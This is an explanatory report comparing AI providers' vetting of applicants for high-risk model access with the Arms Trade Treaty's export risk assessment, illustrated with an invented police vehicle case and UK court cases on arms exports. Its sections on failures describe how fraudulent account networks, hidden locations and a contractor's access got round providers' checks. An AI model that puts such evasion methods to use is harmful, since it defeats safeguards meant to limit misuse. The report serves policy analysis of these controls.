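A false statement is a material breach of the contract, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone violates the terms using the approved logins, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. These terms give a university or drug company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but they would do little to deter a shell company with no assets. They also don't help OpenAI detect a false statement before it grants access.

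Legitimate biology research at a credible institution can still worry a provider. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher at such an institution outside the United States was using Claude to help plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu. Anthropic judged that the work could help detect a natural pandemic strain early, but could also help someone create one. The researcher had hidden their location to use Claude from an unsupported region, so a location check could have given grounds for refusal. But a reviewer who looked only at qualifications, affiliation and research plans might well have approved access.

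An applicant may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have described its purpose wrongly without lying.

Carter and Butchello describe how developers could check users more strictly as the risk of a biological tool increases. For a low-risk tool, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At the next level, the developer also speaks to the user or checks a government ID, and looks for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. A user without these can offer a reasonable explanation instead. Carter and Butchello also suggest training on preventing misuse, if a suitable course exists.

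Most of these checks establish that other scientists recognise the applicant. This makes it harder to pass off an invented laboratory as real, but a recognised scientist can still misuse a tool.

### Does the work need this access?

Even a trustworthy applicant may not need the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic checks for this need most directly with Specialized Access, by asking what the applicant can't do with the tier below. Carter and Butchello propose that before a developer hands over a full copy of one of the highest-risk biological tools, it should check a grant or other funding document, confirm that the applicant's institution supports or oversees the project, or contact someone else there who knows the plans.

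Contacting a colleague is especially useful because a dishonest applicant would have to deceive or recruit a second person. Funding and support show that a project exists, but the scientist could still use the tool for something else.

Requiring applicants to show that they need access does more to reduce the number of people with access than to identify the dishonest ones. Anthropic also limits access among the customer's own staff. An organisation with Red Team Access can add only members of the team named in its application, and Anthropic advises it not to give special access to employees outside security work.

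Carter and Butchello based their checks on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. If an order doesn't resemble any pathogen or toxin, best practice is for the company to confirm the customer's institution. If it does, the company looks more closely at the customer's identity and project, and often asks for proof that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Even the framework's strictest checks don't go that far, because a biological AI tool produces designs but no physical material. DNA companies can also judge need more easily, because they know exactly which sequence the customer wants before they decide, while a model provider approves an account before it sees most of the account's requests.

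### How much a quick review can check

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access leaves time to verify an ID, look up a business and read a description of the work, but rarely to trace ownership through several countries or wait for a former client to reply. The review is therefore mainly an identity check, combined with a judgement about whether the stated work is plausible.

The two-week target for Red Team Access allows time for a fuller investigation, but an application may spend much of that time in a queue. Anthropic says links to public sources speed up a review, which suggests that reviewers spend much of their effort checking applications against registers and directories. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, which helps honest ones who chose the wrong account or sent a broken link but also gives dishonest ones a chance to improve their story.

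### Where the checks have failed

The best-documented failures involve ordinary accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms did not permit it here, and the companies were in a region Anthropic doesn't serve.

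Anthropic later disclosed a much larger case. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. At the campaign's peak, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

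These cases show that Anthropic's ordinary sign-up let in large numbers of customers the company meant to exclude. They provide much less evidence about how well photo ID checks or reviews of professional evidence work. Anthropic doesn't ask every customer for ID, and many of these accounts probably never faced an ID check. It can now require one when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

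In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited these special routes most often. It did not say how many fraudulent accounts had come through each route, or what checks their owners had passed.

Much less information is available about the stricter programmes. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Vetting may have kept attackers out, but they also had little reason to apply for Mythos when easier targets were available. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, gave up on the public Fable model and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

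One known breach bypassed customer vetting. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. One member's job at a contractor helped the group get in. Anthropic told The Next Web that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that the access had spread further. To guard against this, providers need to check their suppliers' staff as well as their customers.

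OpenAI has had problems too, though it has published few details. In August it announced plans to do more to keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). It has also apologised for an error that disrupted some members' access, and asked those affected to reapply without guaranteeing that they would get back in. Neither company has published how many malicious applicants its programme has approved or how many honest ones it has rejected, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

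### Privacy, exclusion and intent

Some users object to handing over a passport. TechRadar reported that Claude users worried that the company might store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. It also promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing. These promises address the main commercial worries, but users still have to trust two companies with their documents, and Anthropic says it will disclose the data in response to valid legal demands. This may deter researchers with good reason to stay anonymous.

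The checks also make access harder to get for people without an established employer. An individual who wants Daybreak needs a paid plan, an accepted ID and a hardware key. A new testing firm may be highly skilled but less than a year old. Testers in poorer countries may struggle to pay for the certificates that would prove their skills. OpenAI's 2025 check accepted IDs only from supported countries.

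Providers have made some allowances. Anthropic opened Defense Access to individuals and gave small testing firms a way to apply without formal accreditation. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to request subsidised access. The subsidies help applicants who can't afford the product, but the offer doesn't guarantee that they are eligible or will get access.

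Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted more flexible criteria. One argued that a person should assess the evidence, because automated checks can't account for unusual circumstances. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result of its ID check for API organisations and that it can't give further details about a decision, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. Anthropic lets people whose ID check fails contact it for help. More human review would probably be fairer to unusual applicants, but it would also cost more and take longer.

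A more basic objection is that proving a person's identity doesn't prove good intentions. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that anyone who thinks it is enough to control who gets access has "a false sense of security". Litan pointed out that criminals can take over a verified user's account, and wanted companies to watch for abnormal behaviour as well. OpenAI concedes much of this argument in its application form, and Anthropic likewise concluded from its biology cases that it needs to combine filters, checks on users and retained data.

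Identity checks can still make a ban more effective. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. If each new account had required a live selfie matching a genuine passport, the operator would have had to find another person willing to verify their identity for each one.

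## The risk test in the Arms Trade Treaty, step by step

Once a provider has identified an applicant, it has to judge how much harm the applicant might do. Providers publish little about how they make this judgement, but the Arms Trade Treaty sets out steps for making it. A licensing officer first checks whether the treaty bans the transfer outright. If it doesn't, the officer assesses a list of possible harms, considers ways to reduce them, and refuses the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty doesn't define several of its most important words, so two officers can follow every step and still reach different decisions.

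In this invented case, a manufacturer wants to sell 60 armoured combat vehicles to another country's national police. Armed gangs there ambush rural patrols and killed 30 officers last year. Three years ago, police in older armoured vehicles broke up a protest in the capital and killed 11 people. A court convicted two officers, but the interior ministry later promoted their commander. The army, which is fighting rebels in the north and faces credible allegations of war crimes, has borrowed police vehicles at least once. Two licensing officers, Ana and Tom, read the same file.

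### Article 6: transfers the treaty bans outright

Article 6 covers imports, transit and brokering (arranging arms deals between other parties) as well as exports. A state must refuse any transfer that would breach binding UN Security Council measures, such as an arms embargo, or the state's other treaty obligations, such as a ban on transferring landmines. Embargoes generally prohibit indirect supply too. The *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* from Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for arms control, therefore advises officers to consider diversion at this first stage.

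The remaining ban applies if the state knows, when it authorises the transfer, that the arms "would be used" in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as knowledge. Some argue that the state must be certain, or nearly so, a demanding standard they borrow from the law on complicity between states. *Impact of arms transfers on the enjoyment of human rights* (2017), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), quotes an official commentary under which the assisting state must have been aware of the wrongdoing and have intended to facilitate it. Control Arms replies that Article 6, unlike complicity law, exists to prevent future crimes rather than assign blame for past ones. An atrocity is usually under way by the time anyone can prove it to a court's standard.

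The drafting history partly supports Control Arms. An early draft banned only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" atrocities. *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a 2015 law journal article that shares the treaty's name, points out that this would have made the ban almost useless, because the supplier would have had to be an active accomplice. Negotiators dropped the phrase, but they were arguing about intent, and according to the same article they never considered the ambiguities of "knowledge". The text doesn't settle whether an official who should have known, but didn't, has broken the treaty.

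Control Arms avoids the argument by asking how likely the atrocity is. The licensing officer considers whether the recipient has the intent and the capability to commit it, then rates the likelihood as low, medium or high. The officer refuses the licence if the rating is high, and probably also if it is medium. The officer must also take into account what the rest of the government knows, such as a UN report that its diplomats have discussed.

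In the invented case, no embargo applies. Ana and Tom agree that the deaths at one protest do not amount to a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They disagree about the north. Ana thinks the police are ordering the vehicles for police work, while Tom asks what would stop the army from borrowing police vehicles again. Control Arms recommends a robust assessment in a similar case, where a country's military faces reports of violations and its police or customs service, far from the fighting, wants small arms. Tom accepts that one loan is too little evidence for a ban, so both officers move on to Article 7.

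### Article 7: the harms an exporter must assess

Article 7 applies only to exports, and the assessment must be "objective and non-discriminatory". In *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, part of a legal commentary on the treaty, Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016) accept that governments will consider politics when they sell arms, but argue that a state must write detailed guidelines and apply them consistently. If Ana's government would refuse these vehicles to a rival whose police had the same record, it shouldn't sell them to an ally.

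The officer has to assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security", and whether the recipient could use them to commit or facilitate:

- a serious violation of humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict;
- a serious violation of human rights law;
- an offence under a terrorism treaty that the exporting state has joined;
- an offence under a treaty on transnational organised crime that it has joined.

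Casey-Maslen and colleagues read "would" as requiring a high probability, so the change from "would" to "could" means that a claimed benefit to peace needs stronger evidence than a possible abuse does. The one-page summary in Control Arms' *Indicator checklist for compliance with ATT Arts 6 & 7* (2026) swaps the two words. An officer following it literally would ask whether the police "would" commit abuses, which is a harder test to meet than the treaty's. The swap is probably a mistake, since the rest of the guidance is cautious.

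Experts also disagree about whose peace and security count. Casey-Maslen and colleagues include the exporting state's own. Amnesty International's *Applying the Arms Trade Treaty to Ensure the Protection of Human Rights* (2015) objects that the treaty refers to international peace and security and doesn't mention national security as such. If Ana's government wants to sell the vehicles partly because the police help it catch smugglers, that benefit counts on Casey-Maslen and colleagues' reading but probably not on Amnesty's.

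The treaty doesn't define a "serious" violation either. Amnesty would count a violation as serious because of its scale or the harm to a single victim, so one unlawful killing is enough. The protest deaths clearly qualify. Ana and Tom have to decide how likely the police are to do something similar again.

### What "facilitate" covers

Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) takes "facilitate" to mean "make easier". On this reading, armoured vehicles that carry detainees to a prison where guards abuse them facilitate the abuse. A narrower reading would allow many sales of armoured vehicles, since they often help people commit abuses without directly injuring anyone.

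Casey-Maslen and colleagues also include arms that are one or more steps removed from the violation, such as guns used to round up people whom others later execute. But they draw on the law of complicity and ask that the arms contribute significantly to the illegal act. The Harvard clinic rejects tying the test too closely to that law because an export officer is trying to prevent harm, not allocate blame. Control Arms makes much the same argument under Article 6.

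Suppose the file also contains a UN report of sexual assaults on women held at two police stations. The new vehicles would sometimes take detainees there. Ana points out that the police could use ordinary vans instead. Under the complicity rules, this isn't a complete defence, because help can be unlawful even if the crime would have happened without it. She can still argue that driving detainees to the station contributes too little to the assaults. Tom, who follows the Harvard clinic, needs to show only that the vehicles make the abuse easier.

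Article 7(4) requires the officer to take account of the risk of serious gender-based violence, or serious violence against women and children. Control Arms (2025) divides this assessment into four steps: identify which kinds of violence are common in the recipient country, decide whether they are serious, check whether the government acts effectively against them, and determine whether there is an overriding risk that the arms could contribute to them. In a statement to the treaty's August conference, Gallagher (2026) welcomed the addition of a flowchart on the subject to the treaty's practical guidance. Officers may still struggle to find data that connect a type of weapon to such violence.

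The paragraph on gender-based violence was a compromise, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues conclude that a risk of such violence requires a state to refuse an export only if the violence also falls under one of the harms listed earlier in Article 7. On the Harvard clinic's reading, nearly all gender-based violence falls under those harms, because it is a serious human rights violation whenever state agents commit it or the state fails to take adequate steps to prevent, investigate and punish it. Assaults of this kind by police officers in a police station would count on either reading.

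### The indicators, and where two honest assessors part

Amnesty's guidance contains dozens of questions about the recipient country, the equipment, the end user and its control over its weapons. It suggests answering them from UN documents, embassies, human rights reports, academic research, local organisations and reliable news coverage. The table condenses those questions and adds Control Arms' tests of intent and capability.

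| Indicator | What the invented file shows | Ana's reading | Tom's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties and laws | The country has joined the main treaties and passed laws to apply them | The commitment is real | The same laws were in force when police shot protesters |
| Investigation and punishment | Two officers convicted, their commander promoted | The courts work | Senior officers escape punishment |
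| Past misuse of similar equipment | One protest, three years ago | An isolated incident | The same force, with the same type of vehicle |
| Training and chain of command | A quarter of officers have taken a new crowd-control course | The force is improving | Most officers haven't taken it |
| Match between order and need | Rural patrols need about 40 vehicles; the police want 60 | The rest are spares | The rest could go to the capital |
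| Control over stocks | Good records, but the army borrowed vehicles | The police can trace every vehicle | The records didn't prevent the loan |
| Intent | No evidence of an order to shoot; an election is due next year | No plan to attack protesters | The government will have a motive to stop protests |
| Capability | The old vehicles are few and unreliable | The new ones mainly protect patrols | They let police confront crowds in several cities at once |

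Neither officer has ignored evidence or misread it. Amnesty advises that an isolated violation may not justify refusal, whereas a pattern, or a failure to punish abuses, makes an overriding risk more likely. But it doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern or how long a force must behave well before an old pattern stops counting. Control Arms' scale of low, medium and high has no percentages. An officer who uses the checklists will remember to ask about the promoted commander but must still decide how much weight to give the promotion.

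### Diversion and mitigation

Article 11 requires an exporter to assess the risk of diversion. Amnesty notes that this duty covers complete weapons but doesn't expressly extend to ammunition or parts. Article 7 does cover ammunition and parts, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues argue that it implicitly requires the same assessment, since an officer can hardly judge what someone might do with a shipment without asking who might end up with it.

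If the police vehicles are diverted, it will most likely be through another loan to the army. That would move them from a force with one known shooting to one accused of war crimes. Tom's concern about the army wasn't strong enough to trigger the ban in Article 6, but it is relevant again here, where the threshold is lower.

Before deciding, the officer must consider measures that could reduce the risks. The treaty gives two examples, confidence-building measures and programmes that the two states develop together, but doesn't oblige the exporter to adopt any. Amnesty's suggestions include:

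- better records of who may carry and use each weapon;
- secure storage and regular audits;
- practical training in the lawful use of force, with later checks on how the trained officers behave;
- promises about use and resale, and confirmation of delivery.

Casey-Maslen and colleagues advise caution about these measures, because training and new storage systems can take a long time to take effect. Suppose the exporting government offers the police a two-year training programme, but the vehicles will arrive in six months, before the election. Ana thinks the programme reduces the risk somewhat, but Tom thinks it does almost nothing for the period he is most worried about. They might agree to deliver 40 vehicles for rural patrols and hold back the other 20 until the training is complete, which would reduce the risk in the capital without depending on a promise.

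### What makes a risk "overriding"

Suppose the buyer insists on all 60 vehicles. Ana and Tom compromise on a 30% chance that the police will use them in another serious abuse, and agree that the available measures would cut this only to 25%. Whether they must now refuse depends on what "overriding" means.

When they ratified the treaty, Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they must refuse an export if the harm is more likely than not after mitigation. If the risk were 25%, the export of the vehicles could go ahead. This test is easy to state, but it takes no account of severity beyond the treaty's list of harms, so it would allow an export with a 40% chance of leading to a massacre.

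New Zealand reads "overriding" as "substantial". A one-in-four chance of more deaths could well count as substantial, so its officers would probably refuse the export. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this kind of reading consistent with the treaty's aim of reducing human suffering.

The clinic itself proposes that a risk is overriding if mitigation can't remove or substantially reduce it. A fall from 30% to 25% is small, so this test would again block the export. Taken literally, it would also block an export with a 1% risk that nothing could reduce. But the clinic mostly applies the test to risks that are already clear or substantial, and doubts that an export carrying such a risk could contribute to peace and security.

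Amnesty International instead weighs the risk against the benefit. The exporter must first show that the sale would make a clear, lawful contribution to peace and security, and then that the possible harms aren't grave and likely enough to override it. Ana could approve the vehicles under this test because ambushes are killing 30 officers a year. Tom could accept the same test and still refuse if he thought 40 vehicles would protect the patrols just as well.

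Control Arms combines likelihood with impact. A risk can be overriding because the harm is very likely, or because it would be very serious even if it is less likely. Police killing protesters would be serious enough that a 25% chance of it probably means refusal.

The wording and the negotiations suggest that officers should weigh the risks against any contribution to peace. Casey-Maslen and colleagues note that the dictionary defines "overriding" as more important than other considerations, and that the treaty would not need to mention a contribution to peace if officers weren't supposed to balance the two. Several states tried and failed to replace "overriding" with "substantial". At least one influential state wanted to remain able to arm governments under pressure despite the risk of misuse.

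Weighing has a serious drawback, though, because the government that wants to make the sale also estimates its benefits, and it can usually find a security argument for arming a friendly state. Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, has warned that such reasoning is close to the view that the end justifies the means, which conflicts with the theory and practice of human rights. The commentary allows that a fixed threshold could become the accepted reading if enough states adopt one.

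### "Clear risk" in the European Union and Britain

EU governments also assess arms exports against eight criteria in a binding document, Common Position 2008/944/CFSP. Under the human rights criterion, as OHCHR quoted it in 2017, they had to refuse a licence if there was a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression. They also had to exercise "special caution and vigilance" with countries where serious violations had been established.

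The EU revised the Common Position and its user's guide in 2025, but the chair of the EU's arms export working group still described the threshold as "clear risk" in March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). Britain's Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, announced in December 2021, use the same phrase, ruling out a licence if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the goods to commit or facilitate internal repression or a serious violation of humanitarian law.

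The clear risk test is stricter in that a benefit to peace and security can't cancel out a clear risk of repression. Requiring the risk to be clear is demanding, but the officer has to foresee only that the police *might* misuse the vehicles. Tom would find this test easy to meet, given the previous shooting, the same type of vehicle and the approaching election. Ana would have to argue that one incident three years ago leaves the risk unclear. She couldn't justify the sale by pointing to the ambushes, but she could use them as evidence of what the police want the vehicles for.

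Neither "clear" nor "overriding" is defined, and each EU government makes its own licensing decisions. But they consult one another about refusals and record them in a confidential database, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to try another country unnoticed.

### Reassessment after approval

Suppose Ana's view prevails, and police use the first 20 vehicles against an election protest and kill several people. Article 7(7) encourages the exporting state to reassess the licence, after consulting the importing state if appropriate. The exporting state may then suspend or revoke the rest of the licence, but doesn't have to. Export licences commonly last one to five years, so the police could receive the other 40 vehicles long after the evidence behind the decision is out of date.

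Negotiators weakened this paragraph as part of a deal over another article. In March 2026, Control Arms was the only speaker to address reassessment in the treaty's working group. It said that states should not treat reassessment as optional and that open-ended licences were inconsistent with it.

### The same questions for an AI access request

Suppose the police force has a cyber unit that tests government computers, and the unit applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access so it can write exploits. The unit could truthfully supply everything the programme requires of a government red team, including its leader's name and a redacted test report. A reviewer could learn that another part of the force had broken into journalists' phones only by looking beyond the application.

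| Treaty question | The question for the cyber unit | Counterpart in providers' published criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Is the transfer banned outright? | Is the unit in an excluded country, or does it want a prohibited use? | Yes: Anthropic's unsupported regions and banned activities |
| Would it contribute to peace and security? | Would access make computer systems safer? | Yes: OpenAI considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity |
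| Could the recipient commit a listed harm? | Could the unit spy on the government's critics? | Partial: OpenAI considers "risk" but doesn't list the harms to assess |
| Could the arms facilitate a harm? | Could its findings help another agency break into a newspaper? | None |
| Is there a risk of gender-based violence? | Could officers use the exploits to track former partners? | None |
| What is the recipient's record? | Has the force hacked people unlawfully before? | Unclear: OpenAI verifies "trust"; Anthropic's evidence mainly shows that a team is real and skilled |
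| Could someone divert the arms? | Could the intelligence service borrow the unit's access? | Yes: bans on resale and limits on users |
| Can mitigation reduce the risk? | Would a lower tier, tighter security or monitoring help? | Yes |
| What level of risk requires refusal? | How likely and how serious must misuse be? | None |
| Should the supplier reassess? | Has the unit's activity changed? | Yes: providers can narrow or withdraw access |

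The providers' answers are strongest where they control the product and weakest on harm to people outside the transaction, which is the main subject of Article 7. Their reviewers may well consider such harm privately, but the providers publish no threshold, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the reviewer thought misuse was likely or thought it was unlikely but too dangerous to risk.

A provider could check a police force's record fairly easily, because Amnesty's sources include public reports on governments and their security forces. Most of the indicators would be little help in assessing a freelance researcher, because no UN body has reported on that person's conduct and there may be no employer, court record or chain of command to examine.

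## How states have applied the arms export criteria

Real licensing officers disagree for the same reasons as Ana and Tom, and they often work for a government that wants the sale. Few governments explain how their officers decide. The best evidence comes from two reviews of national practice, published statistics, and a few lawsuits that forced ministers to disclose their reasoning.

### Inside a licensing office

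Britain's Export Control Joint Unit combines staff from the business, foreign and defence ministries. According to the *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), the foreign ministry's staff assess whether a buyer might use the goods for repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. They can consult embassies, human rights organisations and credible news reports. The defence ministry's staff consider whether anyone might use the goods against British or allied forces, and the two ministries assess the risk of diversion together. Both advise the business secretary, who makes the final decision.

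The minister who speaks for British industry also decides whether to refuse its exports. Refusals also take extra work, because the departments hold a meeting if an adviser recommends one, a step the published process doesn't include for approvals. The unit has recently introduced a quicker procedure for simple refusals.

The unit received almost 15,000 applications for standard licences in 2025. It aims to finish 70% of them within 20 working days, but managed only 53% on its newer computer system. To speed up, it has begun to assess some similar complex applications in batches, and one team of advisers is trying out an automated tool for sorting cases.

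Vestner (2019), in *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, examined how countries had put the Arms Trade Treaty into practice. He read all 58 public reports that members had filed on the subject, studied the laws and policies of 20 states, and questioned officials. Most states had criteria on human rights and humanitarian law close to the treaty's. Criteria on peace and security varied widely, and few states had explicit ones on terrorism, organised crime or gender-based violence. States' rules generally covered weapons a buyer would use to commit an abuse, but not weapons that would only facilitate one.

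The states were much vaguer about how much risk should stop an export. Many had to refuse an export if the risk was "clear", "high" or "substantial", but they rarely defined these words. For some harms, officials only had to "take into account" the risk, so they could note it and approve the sale anyway. Even after interviewing officials, Vestner couldn't establish how they weighed one consideration against another.

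Officials also considered benefits that the treaty doesn't mention. Most national policies required them to take account of the effect on their country's defence industry. To maintain its defence capacity, one state had to approve any export it had no reason to refuse. At least two others banned arms exports unless a special foreign or security policy interest justified them, but accepted maintaining the defence industry as such an interest.

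*Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer 2021), a SIPRI paper, explains why the negotiators left so much open to interpretation. Exporting governments wanted to interpret the treaty themselves, and those that use arms sales to maintain alliances also wanted to be able to put foreign policy first. Many importers didn't want outsiders to question their choice of weapons, and hardly any government wanted an international body to rule on individual sales. Beijer adds that most exporters already considered arguments for a sale as well as against it. He welcomes the treaty's reference to peace and security because it makes this practice explicit.

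### Why a low refusal rate proves little

A British standard licence generally lets one exporter ship specified goods to a specified recipient, up to a set quantity. In 2025 Britain granted 10,416 standard licences and refused 501, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). It therefore refused about 4.6% of the applications it decided. In the first three months of 2026 it granted 2,594 and refused 110, or about 4%.

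The government also publishes its reasons for refusing licences. The figures below include a few refusals of licences to arrange deals between other countries, and one refusal can have several reasons.

| Reason | Refusals citing it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Diversion to an undesirable user or use | 437 |
| Military use of goods that aren't on the control lists | 194 |
| National security of Britain and its allies | 113 |
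| Arms embargoes | 74 |
| Preservation of peace and security | 45 |
| Internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law | 35 |
| Use of unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction | 34 |

The criterion that matters most to human rights campaigners accounted for 35 refusals, or about one in 300 decisions to grant or refuse a licence. Diversion accounted for more than twelve times as many refusals. This may be because officers find it easier to refuse a doubtful middleman than to tell a foreign government that it might commit war crimes, but the figures don't show how many applications raised each problem.

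A 95% approval rate can overstate how readily an office approves exports, because exporters who expect a refusal may never apply and others give up partway. In 2025, 1,226 standard applications were either withdrawn by the exporter or stopped by the unit because it hadn't received information it had asked for. If the unit had refused all of these, the refusal rate would have been about 14%.

Many applications are also easy to approve. The United States was the most common destination in 2025, and the most common non-military goods were equipment and software for information security. An office could be strict about dangerous sales and still have a low refusal rate if it handled enough routine ones.

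The number of licences doesn't show how many weapons a country exports either. One licence may cover a single rifle and another a large order of missiles. Exporters estimate the value of each licence themselves, and some exaggerate it so that they won't exceed the licence's limit. This may help explain why the total value fell from £143 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025. Britain also granted 247 open licences to individual exporters in 2025, which generally set no limit on quantity and can last up to five years. The government doesn't yet publish figures on how much exporters ship.

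Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Britain refused an average of 304 standard licences a year between 2008 and 2024, but at least 500 in each of the last three years. The unit attributes much of the increase to stricter controls on military end use, which the government introduced in May 2022 and applied to China. Officers may therefore have refused more exports without becoming more cautious about human rights.

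### Saudi Arabia and the war in Yemen

Lawsuits show individual licensing decisions in much more detail. In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen, partly with British-made aircraft and bombs. UN experts and human rights organisations reported strikes that killed civilians. The Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, argued in court that the government had to stop licensing the weapons because there was a clear risk of further violations of international humanitarian law. The High Court rejected its claim in 2017.

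The Court of Appeal reversed part of that decision in June 2019. Officials had tracked reports of individual air strikes but had not tried to conclude whether the coalition had broken humanitarian law. They had relied instead on other evidence, including Saudi assurances and Britain's close contact with the Saudi military. The judges ruled that it was irrational not to try, even if the evidence on some strikes was too poor to reach a conclusion. They told the government to make its decisions again, but did not decide for themselves whether there was a clear risk.

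The UK government promised to stop granting new licences for equipment that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, while exports under existing licences continued. Officials still granted some new licences by mistake, and in September 2019 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, apologised to the court.

In July 2020 Truss announced that officials had assessed the past strikes. They had found some credible incidents that they treated as violations, but considered these "isolated incidents" because they had happened at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons. The government therefore found no clear risk and started granting licences again.

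The campaigners sued again and lost in the High Court in June 2023. The judges heard some of the evidence in secret. They considered whether a reasonable minister could have reached the government's conclusion, not whether the conclusion was right.

The campaigners therefore won an assessment of past conduct and a pause of about a year in new licences, but no lasting change in policy. The outcome depended largely on how officials grouped the incidents. Strikes on a market, a funeral and a hospital look unconnected if officials sort them by target and cause, but look like a pattern if they count how often the same air force has hit civilians.

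### Britain's exception for F-35 parts

British officials examined past conduct more systematically when war began in Gaza. The High Court's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) describes the process. On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, the licensing unit began reviewing all licences for exports to Israel. A separate team used news media, aid organisations, the Israeli government and an independent log of military incidents to collect evidence on whether Israel was complying with humanitarian law. Reliable information about specific strikes was scarce, partly because Israel limited what it shared.

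In June 2024, British officials concluded that Israel was committed to complying with the law. They reversed that conclusion in July, the same month that Britain changed government, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. The foreign secretary then advised that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations, and called this "the only conclusion available to him".

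On 2 September 2024 Britain's business secretary suspended about 30 of some 350 licences, those for items that Israel might use in Gaza. He exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, which eight partner countries build together. Britain is the only supplier of many critical parts, including ejection seats. Some parts go into a shared pool of spares that Israel, a customer of the programme, can also draw on. Britain could block shipments that it knew were going to Israel, but it generally couldn't tell who would receive a part from the pool. The defence secretary advised that suspending the F-35 licences would disrupt the whole programme and weaken NATO.

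Britain's clear risk test doesn't let a minister weigh such a benefit against the risk. Officials therefore told the business secretary that he could depart from the criteria. When the government published the criteria in 2021, it reserved the right to announce specific measures for specific cases, and he used that right.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, but in June 2025 the High Court refused it permission to bring the claim. The judges declined to decide whether the exception broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions or the Genocide Convention, because Parliament had not made the relevant parts of these treaties domestic law and because they considered such questions of defence and foreign relations a matter for ministers. But they found that the business secretary had reasoned rationally and had a good reason to depart from his own policy.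 Another judge had already ruled out any challenge to how officials assessed Israel's compliance.

Al-Haq then sought permission to appeal, which three Court of Appeal judges refused in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), published that November. They accepted the High Court's finding that the minister had set the criteria aside, so they had no reason to consider whether he had applied them correctly. They also summarised the government's position that the reasons for the exception would outweigh the risk of Israel breaking the law, however great that risk was.

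Campaigners have objected to this reasoning in particular. CAAT complains in *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal* (2025) that the government can't name any upper limit on the crimes it would tolerate. The Global Legal Action Network, whose lawyers supported Al-Haq, argues in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the ruling leaves a gap in accountability. The courts answer that ministers are accountable to Parliament for such decisions. But Parliament could see only part of the case for the exception, because the government gave some of its evidence in secret.

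Al-Haq says its lawsuit, begun in December 2023, contributed to the partial suspension, according to GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO's challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. That is plausible, since officials knew a court might examine their work, but they had begun their review two months before the lawsuit.

### The same aircraft in the Dutch courts

The Netherlands, too, supplies F-35 parts and has to refuse an export if there is a clear risk of serious violations. In 2016 its government issued a permanent general licence that covered deliveries to several countries, including Israel. After October 2023 the trade minister reviewed the licence and let the deliveries continue. Three Dutch organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, asked the courts to stop the deliveries.

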